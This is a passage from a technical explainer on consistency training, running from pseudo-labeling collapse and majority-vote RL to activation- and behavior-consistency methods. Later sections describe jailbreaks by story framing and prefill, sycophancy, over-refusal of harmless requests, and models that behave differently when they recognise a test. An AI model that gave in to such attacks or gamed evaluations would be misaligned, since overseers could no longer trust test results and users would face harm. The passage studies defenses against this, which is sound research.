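| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

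With 500 labels, plain pseudo-labeling may have been worse than ignoring the unlabeled images. A network trained only on the 500 labeled images had a test error of 43.64%, but it used stronger data augmentation, so the comparison is loose.

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. If the blend is 70% one picture and 30% another, the target is 70% the first label and 30% the second:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

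Here x is the image, y is its label, and δ is a random number between 0 and 1. A network trained to give in-between answers for in-between images becomes less overconfident, so its mistakes produce weaker pseudo-labels.

Without a minimum number of labeled images per batch, the network trained mostly on its own guesses, because with 500 labels and batches of 100 images, an average batch contained only about one labeled image. A minimum of 16 supplied correct labels at every step. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty about the images it got wrong rose sharply under plain pseudo-labeling, and that both remedies reduced it.

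However, the remedies needed tuning. Requiring at least 64 labeled images per batch gave an error of 19.40%, which was worse than requiring at least 16. A different network, a Wide ResNet, still had an error of 29.50% with both remedies. Adding light dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) reduced this to 14.14%.

Their loss also contained two terms relevant to collapse, one rewarding decisive predictions and the other rewarding predictions spread evenly across the classes. With 500 labels, a heavy weight on decisiveness and a light one on spread gave an error of 83.96%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Weighting both heavily reduced the error to 23.40%. Keeping the original weights but using 4,000 labels reduced it less, to 33.98%. This suggests that rewarding confidence is risky when little else in the loss keeps the answers varied.

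### Averaged teachers and confidence thresholds

Mean Teacher, a method from 2017, separates the network that makes the labels from the one that learns them. The student trains in the usual way, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With m at 0.99, the teacher reflects roughly the last hundred steps, so a brief error in the student barely affects the labels. In the comparison by Arazo and colleagues, Mean Teacher had a test error of 27.45% on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, compared with 43.64% for training on the labeled images alone. But averaging only helps against temporary errors, because if the student makes the same mistake for long enough, the teacher makes it too.

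FixMatch, from 2020, adds a confidence threshold. The network predicts the class of a slightly altered image, and the prediction becomes a pseudo-label only if its probability exceeds a cutoff such as 95%. The network then learns to give that label to a heavily altered copy of the same image. The threshold removes low-confidence predictions, which are more often wrong, but it lets confident errors through. Confirmation bias makes wrong predictions more confident, so an error that the threshold blocks early in training may pass it later.

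Gilhuber, Hvingelby and colleagues (2023), in *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning*, tested semi-supervised methods on data likely to cause confident errors. They built three difficult versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the first, half of the ten digits had about a tenth as many examples as the rest. In the second, 95% of the images came from a collection with many ambiguous digits. The third had many near-copies of a few writing styles and very few examples of the others.

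Confirmation bias was a problem in all three. When the images to label were chosen at random, the semi-supervised methods sometimes did worse than ordinary training on the labeled images alone. Simple selection rules, such as picking the images the network was least sure about, worked much better. Gilhuber and colleagues also reviewed 51 studies on choosing images to label and found that 38 had tested only on well-established benchmark datasets, which may hide such problems.

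Early errors do the most harm. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, studied FlexMatch, a successor to FixMatch that adjusts its thresholds during training. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell steeply once the number of labels dropped below a certain point. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes of points, its final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training iterations, FlexMatch corrected few of its remaining errors.

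Wen and colleagues then clustered the points to get better pseudo-labels and mixed these in for five passes through the data. The earlier in training they did this, the more it helped. The analogous worry for consistency training is that a model's behavior before fine-tuning largely determines what the training will reinforce.

### How image models avoid giving everything the same representation

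Collapse became a central problem when researchers removed labels from training altogether. Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, introduced SimSiam, which learns to represent images by making two altered copies of each picture agree. An encoder turns the copies into lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂. A small extra network, the predictor, turns z₁ into p₁, a guess at z₂, and turns z₂ into p₂, a guess at z₁. With sg for stop-gradient, the loss is

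$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}D\big(p_1, \mathrm{sg}(z_2)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}D\big(p_2, \mathrm{sg}(z_1)\big)$$

where D is the negative cosine similarity, which reaches its minimum of −1 when the two lists point the same way. An encoder that produces the same list for every picture achieves that minimum.

To test whether the representations were useful, Chen and He froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on top of it to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

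| Version of SimSiam | Accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.7% | No |
| Without stop-gradient | 0.1% | Yes |
| Without the predictor | 0.1% | Yes |
| With a random predictor that never trains | 1.5% | No, but training did not converge |
| Without batch normalization in the added layers | 34.6% | No |

Without stop-gradient, the representations stopped varying between pictures. The loss still quickly reached −1, its best possible value, so the problem would not have been visible from the loss alone.

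Removing the predictor had the same effect even with stop-gradient in place. Without the predictor, each half of the loss moves one copy toward the other, and their combined gradient has the same direction as that of the ordinary symmetric loss but half the size, so the stop-gradient accomplishes nothing. In the adversarial training experiments, by contrast, Waseda and colleagues used stop-gradient to remove one half of the loss entirely.

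Researchers have offered different explanations for why the full method avoids collapse. Chen and He suggested that SimSiam resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centers. SimSiam would alternate between setting a target for each picture and training the encoder to match it. As evidence, they replaced the predictor with a running average of each picture's past representations and still reached 55.0%. But they acknowledged that their hypothesis "does not explain why collapsing is prevented". They guessed that an encoder with random initial weights gives varied outputs, and that alternating updates rarely lead from there to a constant output.

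*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers a different explanation. It splits each representation into a center, which all pictures share, and a residual, which is specific to one picture. Collapse occurs when the center dominates the representation. In SimSiam, part of the gradient weakens the center. In a mirrored version, with the stop-gradient on the predictor's output, the corresponding part strengthens the center, and the model collapses. Stop-gradient therefore prevents collapse only when it is correctly placed and combined with the right component.

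SimSiam also had an easier task than safety training does. It only needed to represent different pictures differently, because a classifier trained later with labels would attach the right names. A language model can avoid collapse and still give varied but wrong answers.

### Searching for knowledge with a consistency loss

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use consistency to find correct answers without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small probe to read its internal activations. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the probe takes the model's activations for the question answered "Yes" and for the question answered "No". It then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

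If "Yes" is true then "No" is false, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency term penalizes any departure from this:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2$$

A probe that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies this perfectly. To rule that out, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero:

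$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \big[\min(p^+, p^-)\big]^2$$

The following examples show what the two terms reward.

| p⁺ ("Yes" is true) | p⁻ ("No" is true) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss. Burns and colleagues recognized that flipping all of a probe's answers would likewise leave its loss unchanged, so in their evaluation they used whichever reading of the probe's output was more accurate.

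Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias toward one option. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

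Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss has no particular connection to knowledge. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. If p⁺ is h and p⁻ is 1 − h, the two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. With 1,000 questions, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of yes-or-no answers have zero loss. The confidence term rules out answering 0.5 to every question, but it still allows every confident pattern of answers, true or false.

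Farquhar and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't show that training would find a useless feature, so they also ran experiments. They took prompts asking whether a film review was positive and added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, many of the probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, while accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

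In another experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert everyone agreed with, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This is close to sycophancy, because the consistency loss picked out a stated opinion, the kind of cue that consistency training aims to make irrelevant. The effect was weaker in an instruction-tuned model, where Alice had to repeat her view several times before the result was similarly clear.

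Some researchers think unsupervised probes find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may or may not be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses the same problem. The original probing method removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a prompt, which is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", but the next most prominent difference isn't necessarily truth.

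### Language models that reward their own majority vote

In 2025, a version of pseudo-labeling became popular for teaching language models to reason. Developers often train models on math problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding solutions whose final answer matches an answer key. Without a key, they can sample many solutions to each problem, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the solutions that reach it. This is also a form of consistency training, in which each pair is two samples from the same prompt.

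He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this reward does to a single problem. Let p be the share of samples that give the majority answer, and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized the reward in each round, the share would become

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

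Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. With β = 1, one round of training raises the wrong answer to 64% and lowers the right one to 21%. After five rounds, the wrong answer reaches 99% and the right one falls below 1%. This is leveling down among the model's own samples, because the better ones change to match the worse. If the right answer had started at 40%, the same formula would have raised it to 99%. Real training takes only part of each step, so it moves more slowly in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%, whether or not that answer is correct.

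The reward can still raise accuracy, because a capable model's most common answer is usually right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model, on its own majority vote over 32 samples per problem. At its peak, the trained model was about twice as accurate as the original on competition problems outside the training data. On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy roughly matched that of training with an answer key.

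On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance of training with an answer key. Accuracy then collapsed while the self-assigned reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer every time is an optimal solution for this reward, because it wins every majority vote.

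He and colleagues tested five such rewards on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, including several based on the model's confidence instead of a vote. All five raised accuracy and then lowered it. Rewarding the total probability of a solution favored short ones, because each extra word multiplies the total by a number below 1. Rewarding low entropy, a measure of how sure the model is about each next word, favored repetition. Accuracy declined more slowly with majority voting and a measure called self-certainty. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

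| Training on the model's own majority vote | Result |
|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, MATH (12,000 problems) | Matched training with a key at its peak; collapsed after more than two passes |
| Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO (about 17,000 problems) | Peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |
| He and colleagues, 32 or 128 DAPO problems | Stable for all 600 steps |
| He and colleagues, 512 or more DAPO problems | Collapsed within 600 steps |

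*Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models of different sizes, all of which trained on MATH.

### Why wrong votes sometimes do no harm

If the reward only strengthens existing answers, it should rarely correct mistakes. He et al. tested this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident.

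Training a model on its own wrong answers can improve its performance on other problems. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. During training on these problems, the model's self-assigned reward rose and the accuracy of its majority answers fell to zero, but its scores on two separate math competitions still improved.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches. A training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to shared weights. If the errors on different problems are unrelated, their updates largely cancel, while the updates from correct votes add up. On five models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority,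 and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

In Wilson and colleagues' analysis, the pattern of errors matters more than the number. If each reward has a chance ε of flipping at random, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. Randomly flipping 30% of the rewards therefore shrinks the expected update to 40% of its size without changing its direction. When they instead flipped 30% by a fixed rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones on every problem, the update no longer pointed in the correct direction.

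This is a problem for safety training if the model's errors are systematic. A model that complies with harmful requests when the user is polite or the request is framed as fiction will probably do so across many requests, so those errors would add up instead of canceling out.

The cancellation also doesn't guarantee a good final result. Wilson and colleagues found that training on correct answers still gave better final results. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that leaving out the wrong votes stabilized training, and that the accuracy of the votes fell steadily before the sharp drop in performance. Errors may start out unrelated and become shared as training continues, which would reconcile the findings. Wilson and colleagues measured how closely the errors aligned at the start and after 10 and 20 steps, long before the collapses in the other studies.

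Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism for how errors could become shared. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers and its own parameter, and all the problems also share a parameter that shifts every answer the same way, such as a preference for a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, but the shared parameter collects updates from all of them. A larger training set slows the individual learning that would keep the answers different, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. Collapse occurs above a critical number of problems, approximately

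$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial random tilt toward one answer, and λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem. F(a) is how fast the model strengthens its preferred answer when the logit for that answer is a, and F* is the maximum of F. For example, when λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the critical number is about 900 problems if the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, and about 8,000 if it does so 73% of the time. Above 79%, in the version with three samples per problem, the shared preference always dies out.

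The formula fits the observation that small training sets are safer. Ding also trained a small Transformer and found that removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions from the network's initial state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, so the theory explains the failure better than it predicts when it will happen.

The starting model also matters. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while a version further trained on worked reasoning did not collapse during the experiment. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models improved under rewards of this kind in math and science, where their earlier training was strong, while Llama models generally did not. A small Llama model succeeded after extra training on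 math text and on step-by-step reasoning.

### What holds the answer in place

In semi-supervised learning, training on the labeled images penalizes a classifier for calling every picture a cat. The labels don't eliminate confirmation bias, as the experiments with 500 labels show, but they keep pushing the classifier toward the right answers. Safety fine-tuning on unlabeled prompts needs another way to correct the model.

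In mathematics, an outside check can catch errors that most of a model's answers share. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the model's majority answer and uses a formal proof check to determine the reward. If the check is inconclusive, the method doesn't reward the majority answer, because doing so would punish exploration and narrow the model's answers. No proof checker can determine whether a model should have refused a request, so a developer would need human labels, a written policy or a separate model to judge.

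Developers can also use a small number of labels to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding out 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, was enough to identify a stopping point close to the best one for several other tests. The equivalent for safety would be a small set of requests with known correct responses, including harmless requests that the model should answer.

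Their other remedy, which needed no correct answers, was to save the original model's majority votes and train on those labels throughout. Training reached about the same accuracy and was much more stable, because the model could no longer gain rewards by changing its own labels. BCT's saved answers also keep the target from drifting, but they preserve any mistakes in it.

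## Does fixing one side as the teacher solve the problem?

Fixing one side as the teacher solves only part of the problem. A stop-gradient or a frozen copy keeps the loss from rewarding worse behavior on the teacher side. Training the other side can still make that behavior worse, because the same weights produce the model's responses to both prompts. The developer also has to choose the right side as the teacher, which is difficult when one of the two prompts is a safety test.

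### Four kinds of teacher

The teacher is whatever supplies the target. A developer defines it by choosing which weights produce the target and which prompts those weights respond to. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when they are asked plainly and 30% when the same requests are placed inside a story, and the developer chooses the plain requests as the reference side.

If the current model is the teacher, with a stop-gradient on the plain request, the target for the story is the model's current refusal rate on the plain request. When a side effect of training lowers that rate from 95% to 90%, the target also drops to 90% at the next step, and nothing in the loss raises it again. Waseda and colleagues used this arrangement for image classifiers, but they also trained on correct labels, which kept the model's predictions on clean images from drifting.

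A teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's, as in Mean Teacher, follows the student more slowly. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026), which compares teachers for reasoning models, includes one whose weights move 5% of the way toward the student's after each update. At that rate, the starting weights make up 36% of the average after 20 updates and less than 1% after 100, so if the student gets worse and stays worse, the teacher soon does too.

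A frozen copy of the model keeps the target at 95% throughout training, although the target can become outdated if the model improves.

The developer can also replace the single clean prompt with a set of reference inputs. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), the model answers the same question in several phrasings, and its majority answer becomes the target for all of them. This improved agreement and average F1, a measure of accuracy, across 11 datasets. But the majority answer depends on which prompts are in the set. If the set contains one plain harmful request and four versions of it framed as stories, and the model refuses the plain request but complies with three of the stories, the majority answer is to comply. Training then teaches the model to comply with the plain request too.

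| Teacher | What can still drift | What a loss of zero guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Current model with stop-gradient | The target and the clean behavior, together | The two sides agree, at whatever level |
| Moving average | The same, after a delay | The wrapped side matches the averaged model's clean side |
| Frozen copy | The clean behavior, but not the target | The wrapped side matches the original clean side |
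| Several reference inputs | The group's answer, unless the weights behind it are frozen | Every prompt matches the group's answer |

### Moving and frozen teachers in practice

In self-distillation, a model learns from its own output by acting as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains extra help, such as a correct solution, and the student learns to do without it. This resembles consistency training in which one side is known to be better. Researchers have compared current, averaged and frozen teachers in this setup.

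The results conflict. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a frozen teacher made training stable but final performance weaker, because it didn't reflect what the student had learned. When the current model was the teacher, small random changes in its word probabilities carried over into the training targets and grew until training diverged. Using a moving average of the student as the teacher kept training stable and worked best.

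*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports the opposite for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Even a teacher updated at the 5% rate shortened the model's responses and reduced its performance more than a fixed teacher. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which the student learns to sound more confident, the teacher picks up some of that confidence, and the next targets are more confident still.

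Both findings can be right, since a moving teacher passes on whatever the student is learning, good or bad. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, describes a compromise in which the developer freezes the teacher but refreshes it periodically. The teacher doesn't absorb the student's drift between refreshes, but each refresh can bring in all the drift since the last one. A frozen teacher seems the better default for a developer who mainly wants to preserve refusals that already work, because missing the student's later improvements matters less in that case. However, none of these experiments measured refusals.

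### Activation consistency training with a frozen target

ACT is a useful example because its loss contains a frozen teacher explicitly. As a Transformer reads a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Irpan and colleagues train the model to produce the same numbers on the wrapped prompt as the original model produced on the clean one:

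$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here h is the list of numbers at token t and layer l, θ is the weights in training, and θ_init is the weights before training. The loss sums the squared differences between the two lists and averages over tokens and layers. The stop-gradient is only a precaution, because training never changes θ_init.

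The two prompts have different lengths, so Irpan and colleagues compare only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both, which leaves out the cue. When they tried matching every token position, the model's behavior diverged.

In a test before any ACT training, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, read the wrapped prompt with activations copied in from the clean one. It avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49% without the copying. Copying activations at a single layer achieved only 65%, which is why ACT covers every layer.

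Freezing the target doesn't stop training from changing the model's activations on the clean prompt, as an invented example shows. Suppose the activations at one layer are two numbers, (2, 0) for the clean prompt and (1, 1) for the wrapped one. The squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2. The model could learn to ignore the cue, which would move the wrapped activations to (2, 0) and leave the clean ones alone. Or it could learn to add (1, −1) to the activations on both prompts. The wrapped activations would then match the frozen target of (2, 0), and the loss would be zero. But the clean activations would now be (3, −1), so the two prompts would be as far apart as before.

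With the current model as the teacher, the loss in that second case would still be 2, because it compares the wrapped activations with the current clean ones. But the loss would be zero if both had moved to (3, −1), or to any other shared point. This loss measures only how closely the two agree, whereas the loss with a frozen teacher measures only distance from the starting point.

Published versions of ACT differ in whether the teacher is fixed. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, the researchers train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. For their internal-matching methods, they switch the adapter off when they run the clean prompt, which gives them a frozen teacher without storing a second model. Africa and Mani describe running the clean prompt through the model again at each training step, without gradients, and don't mention switching off the adapter. That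 appears to make the current model the teacher, so "ACT" results from different papers may not be comparable.

### The clean behavior can still change

BCT's saved answers also fix the target and leave the trained model's clean behavior free. Imran and colleagues write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}\setminus\{x_0\}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where y is the saved answer to the clean prompt x₀, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to prompt x. The sum covers every version of the request except x₀, so the loss never checks how the model now responds to the clean prompt.

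That response still changes. Let f be some measure of the clean behavior, such as the logit for refusing. After a small training step of size η, it changes by approximately

$$\Delta f_{\text{clean}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla f_{\text{clean}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrapped}}$$

The dot product measures how much the weights that matter for one prompt also matter for the other. A frozen target sets what the wrapped response is trained toward, but it doesn't determine the sign or size of this product.

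In the jailbreak experiments by Irpan and colleagues, every prompt in the consistency data was wrapped and, because of their filter, every target was a refusal, so a model could reduce the loss by refusing more often in general. BCT did make Gemini 2.5 Flash less willing to answer harmless requests that looked dangerous. Irpan and colleagues say that developers normally mix in examples that teach a model to answer such requests, but that their experiments left these out to compare the methods in isolation.

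A frozen teacher also failed to prevent side effects in another experiment from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. The researchers gave a Gemma model harmless biographical facts about a person, which can lead it to adopt that person's identity and views. They then trained it to respond to prompts containing facts about Hitler as the original model would without those facts. One method, which matched activations in the parts of the network that process each token separately, stopped the model from adopting any of the 44 personas they tested. But for the 20 benign personas, such as Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, an AI judge's average score for how well the answers matched human values fell from 90 to 60 out of 100.

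The simplest remedy is to add clean prompts to the training data, with the original model's answers as targets. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about audio. It uses the original model's answers even when they are wrong, because the aim is consistency. It makes a sensible exception when masking or extreme noise has destroyed the recording. The target is then "CANNOT DETERMINE", because the model could only match its earlier answer by guessing.

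The earlier toy model, with a general tendency to refuse, a, and a wrapper effect, w, shows why training on clean prompts as well helps. Matching the wrapped prompt to a frozen target of 95% refusal requires only that a − w = 2.94. Many combinations satisfy this, including the one gradient descent found, which raised refusals of harmless requests from 11% to 46%. Training the clean prompt toward the same target also requires a = 2.94, so w must be 0. The model then ignores the wrapper and refuses 11% of harmless requests, as it did before training.

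The clean examples have almost no effect at first, because the model already gives those answers. If the refusal rate on clean prompts falls to 90%, the cross-entropy push on the refusal logit is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, compared with 0.65 for a wrapped prompt at 30%, so the clean examples may need extra weight to stop drift early. A real network also has far more than two adjustable quantities, so keeping its behavior steady on the clean training prompts doesn't guarantee that it stays steady on others.

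### Matching rates instead of answers

Rate-matching consistency training, which Imran and colleagues developed, offers another way to protect the reference side. It matches how often a model does something, whatever words it uses. The model therefore remains free to mention the cue in its reasoning, which could make any remaining influence easier to detect. The method works as follows:

1. The developer collects related prompts and designates one or more as references. In the experiments, one prompt was a multiple-choice question with a cue pointing to a wrong option. The reference was the same question without the cue.
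2. The model answers each prompt N times. Imran and colleagues used 128 samples.
3. A classifier assigns each answer a value T, which is 1 if the answer shows the behavior (here, choosing the suggested option) and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The average of T over the answers to prompt x is that prompt's behavior rate, pₓ.
5. An aggregator, such as the mean or the minimum, combines the rates on the reference prompts into a target, p_ref.
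6. Each answer to a prompt outside the reference set earns a reward of

$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x)$$

In the earlier example, the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −(0.40 − 0.05)(1 − 0.40) = −0.21, and any other answer gets −(0.40 − 0.05)(0 − 0.40) = +0.14, so reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to follow the cue. The rewards average zero across the sample, since 0.4 × (−0.21) + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.

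The calculation would be the same for any other yes-or-no behavior if the target were below the true rate by the same amount. On average, the reward changes the weights in the direction −(pₓ − p_ref)∇pₓ, which is gradient descent on the squared gap ½(pₓ − p_ref)² with p_ref held constant. Using sampled rates instead of true ones introduces an error of order 1/N, which is small with 128 samples. The method also adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

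Each update uses a fresh estimate of p_ref, so the teacher is effectively the current model with a stop-gradient. Answers to the reference prompt aren't rewarded directly, but training can still change p_ref, and the target changes with it.

### Choosing the reference set and the aggregator

The developer can use a single clean reference or include every prompt in the reference set. If the developer includes every prompt and takes their mean, the objective is symmetric and rewards the model for making mistakes on prompts without a cue, as in the earlier example with a 22.5% target.

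Training every version of a question toward the lowest rate among them avoids leveling down when a lower rate is better. If three versions have error rates of 5%, 20% and 40%, the mean is about 22% but the minimum is 5%. Using the minimum as the target leaves the best version alone and pulls the other two toward it, and the developer doesn't need to know beforehand which version is best. If the rate measures how often the model refuses harmful requests, however, the minimum comes from the version on which the model is most compliant, so the developer would have to count compliance instead.

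Sampling error can also make the target too low. Suppose ten prompts all have a true rate of 5%. With 128 samples each, the lowest of the ten estimates, which becomes the target, will typically be a little over 2%. Repeating this at every step could push the rate toward zero. That would be good for errors, but not for something the model should do occasionally, such as asking for clarification. Imran and colleagues didn't test the minimum as a target.

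### The anchor

To stop the target from drifting, Imran and colleagues define an optional anchor reward for answers to the reference prompts:

$$r^{\text{anchor}} = -\big(p_x - p_x^{(0)}\big)(T - p_x)$$

Here pₓ⁽⁰⁾ is the prompt's rate before training. If the uncued rate has risen from 5% to 15%, an uncued answer that chooses the suggested option earns −0.10 × 0.85 = −0.085, and any other answer earns +0.015. The anchor reward has weight α and the consistency reward has weight 1 − α, so α sets the balance between the two goals.

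Imran and colleagues switched off the anchor by setting α to zero in all the experiments they report. They considered this safe because the cue pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, and nothing in the uncued question showed which one. The model therefore couldn't learn to favor that option when the cue was absent. The reference rate could change only through a general shift in the model's answers, such as a change in accuracy.

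This reasoning is sound for their benchmark. They report a small increase in accuracy on uncued questions, which would slightly lower the reference rate and make the target stricter. However, the increase appears in only one of their two models. Accuracy rose from 13% to 18% for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 11% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and both changes were within the margin of error. On a four-option question, that fall would raise the average rate for each wrong option by only about a third of a percentage point.

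The same argument wouldn't work for jailbreaks. A plain request for a phishing script contains everything the model needs to decide whether to refuse, so there is no randomness to keep its compliance rate from rising. A developer who applied rate matching to jailbreaks would have good reason to turn on the anchor, but these experiments provide no evidence of how well it works. Even a perfect anchor would stabilize only the behavior the classifier measures, and only on the prompts in the reference set. It would also preserve the starting rate even if that rate was bad.

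### A refusal term for prefill attacks

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, the researchers didn't rely on the teacher alone to handle prefill attacks, which start the model's reply with words such as "Yes, absolutely". Methods like ACT have almost nothing to match in these attacks, because a language model reads from left to right, so its activations on the user's request are the same whether or not the attacker has added words after it.

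BCT compares outputs instead. The researchers ran the plain request through the base model and recorded its probabilities for the first token of the reply. They then trained the model to give the same probabilities at every point along the attacker's text. If the base model would start to refuse, the trained model learns to do so even after "Yes, absolutely".

They also added a small loss term, with a weight of 0.1, that trained the model on refusals from a public dataset to keep the clean and attacked outputs from "collapsing into a uniform compliance pattern". Freezing the target prevents it from collapsing, but the target can still be compliant from the start. In another of their tests, Gemma-3-27B refused only about half of the harmful requests in ClearHarm, which also supplied the training requests for this experiment. Wherever the base model complies with a plain request, training the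 model to match it teaches the model to comply under attack.

The measure of success was how much higher the model's compliance rate was under attack than on plain requests. BCT reduced this gap from 52 points to zero on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36 points to zero on Gemma-3-27B. With ACT, Llama's gap barely changed, at 50 points, and Gemma's rose to 80.

The gap would also be zero if the model complied with every request, which the refusal term was meant to prevent. The comparison doesn't include BCT without that term, so it doesn't show whether the model would have complied with everything without it. The term adds outside information about which behavior is good, which a consistency loss lacks, but only for harmful requests. To guard against over-refusal, the developer would also need harmless requests with helpful answers.

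### Should tests or deployment be the reference?

So far, the reference has been the side that behaves better. Imran and colleagues want to extend their method to evaluation gaming, where a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. In that case, they propose using the model's behavior in deployment as the reference, even if it is worse than its behavior in tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests and 20% of similar tasks in deployment. With deployment as the reference, misbehaving in a test gets a reward of −(0.02 − 0.20)(1 − 0.02) = +0.176, and behaving well gets −0.0036. Training would then level the model down by design, rewarding it for misbehaving in tests until it did so 20% of the time.

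The case for making test behavior match deployment is that tests are meant to predict deployment. If a model misbehaves 2% of the time in tests but 20% of the time in deployment, a developer who trusts the tests may release a dangerous model. Misbehavior in a well-contained test usually does little harm, and once the measured rate is accurate, the developer can use ordinary safety training to reduce the misbehavior. If the developer instead made deployment match the tests, they would have to check the result with more tests, and a model that recognized those would pass them even if its behavior in deployment hadn't improved.

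*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a post about an Anthropic model, suggests a related approach, in which the developer trains the model on openly hypothetical scenarios and then uses consistency training to make it behave the same way in real ones. The aim is for the model to be good in every situation, so that it matters less whether it recognizes a test. The author is "not super confident" about the idea.

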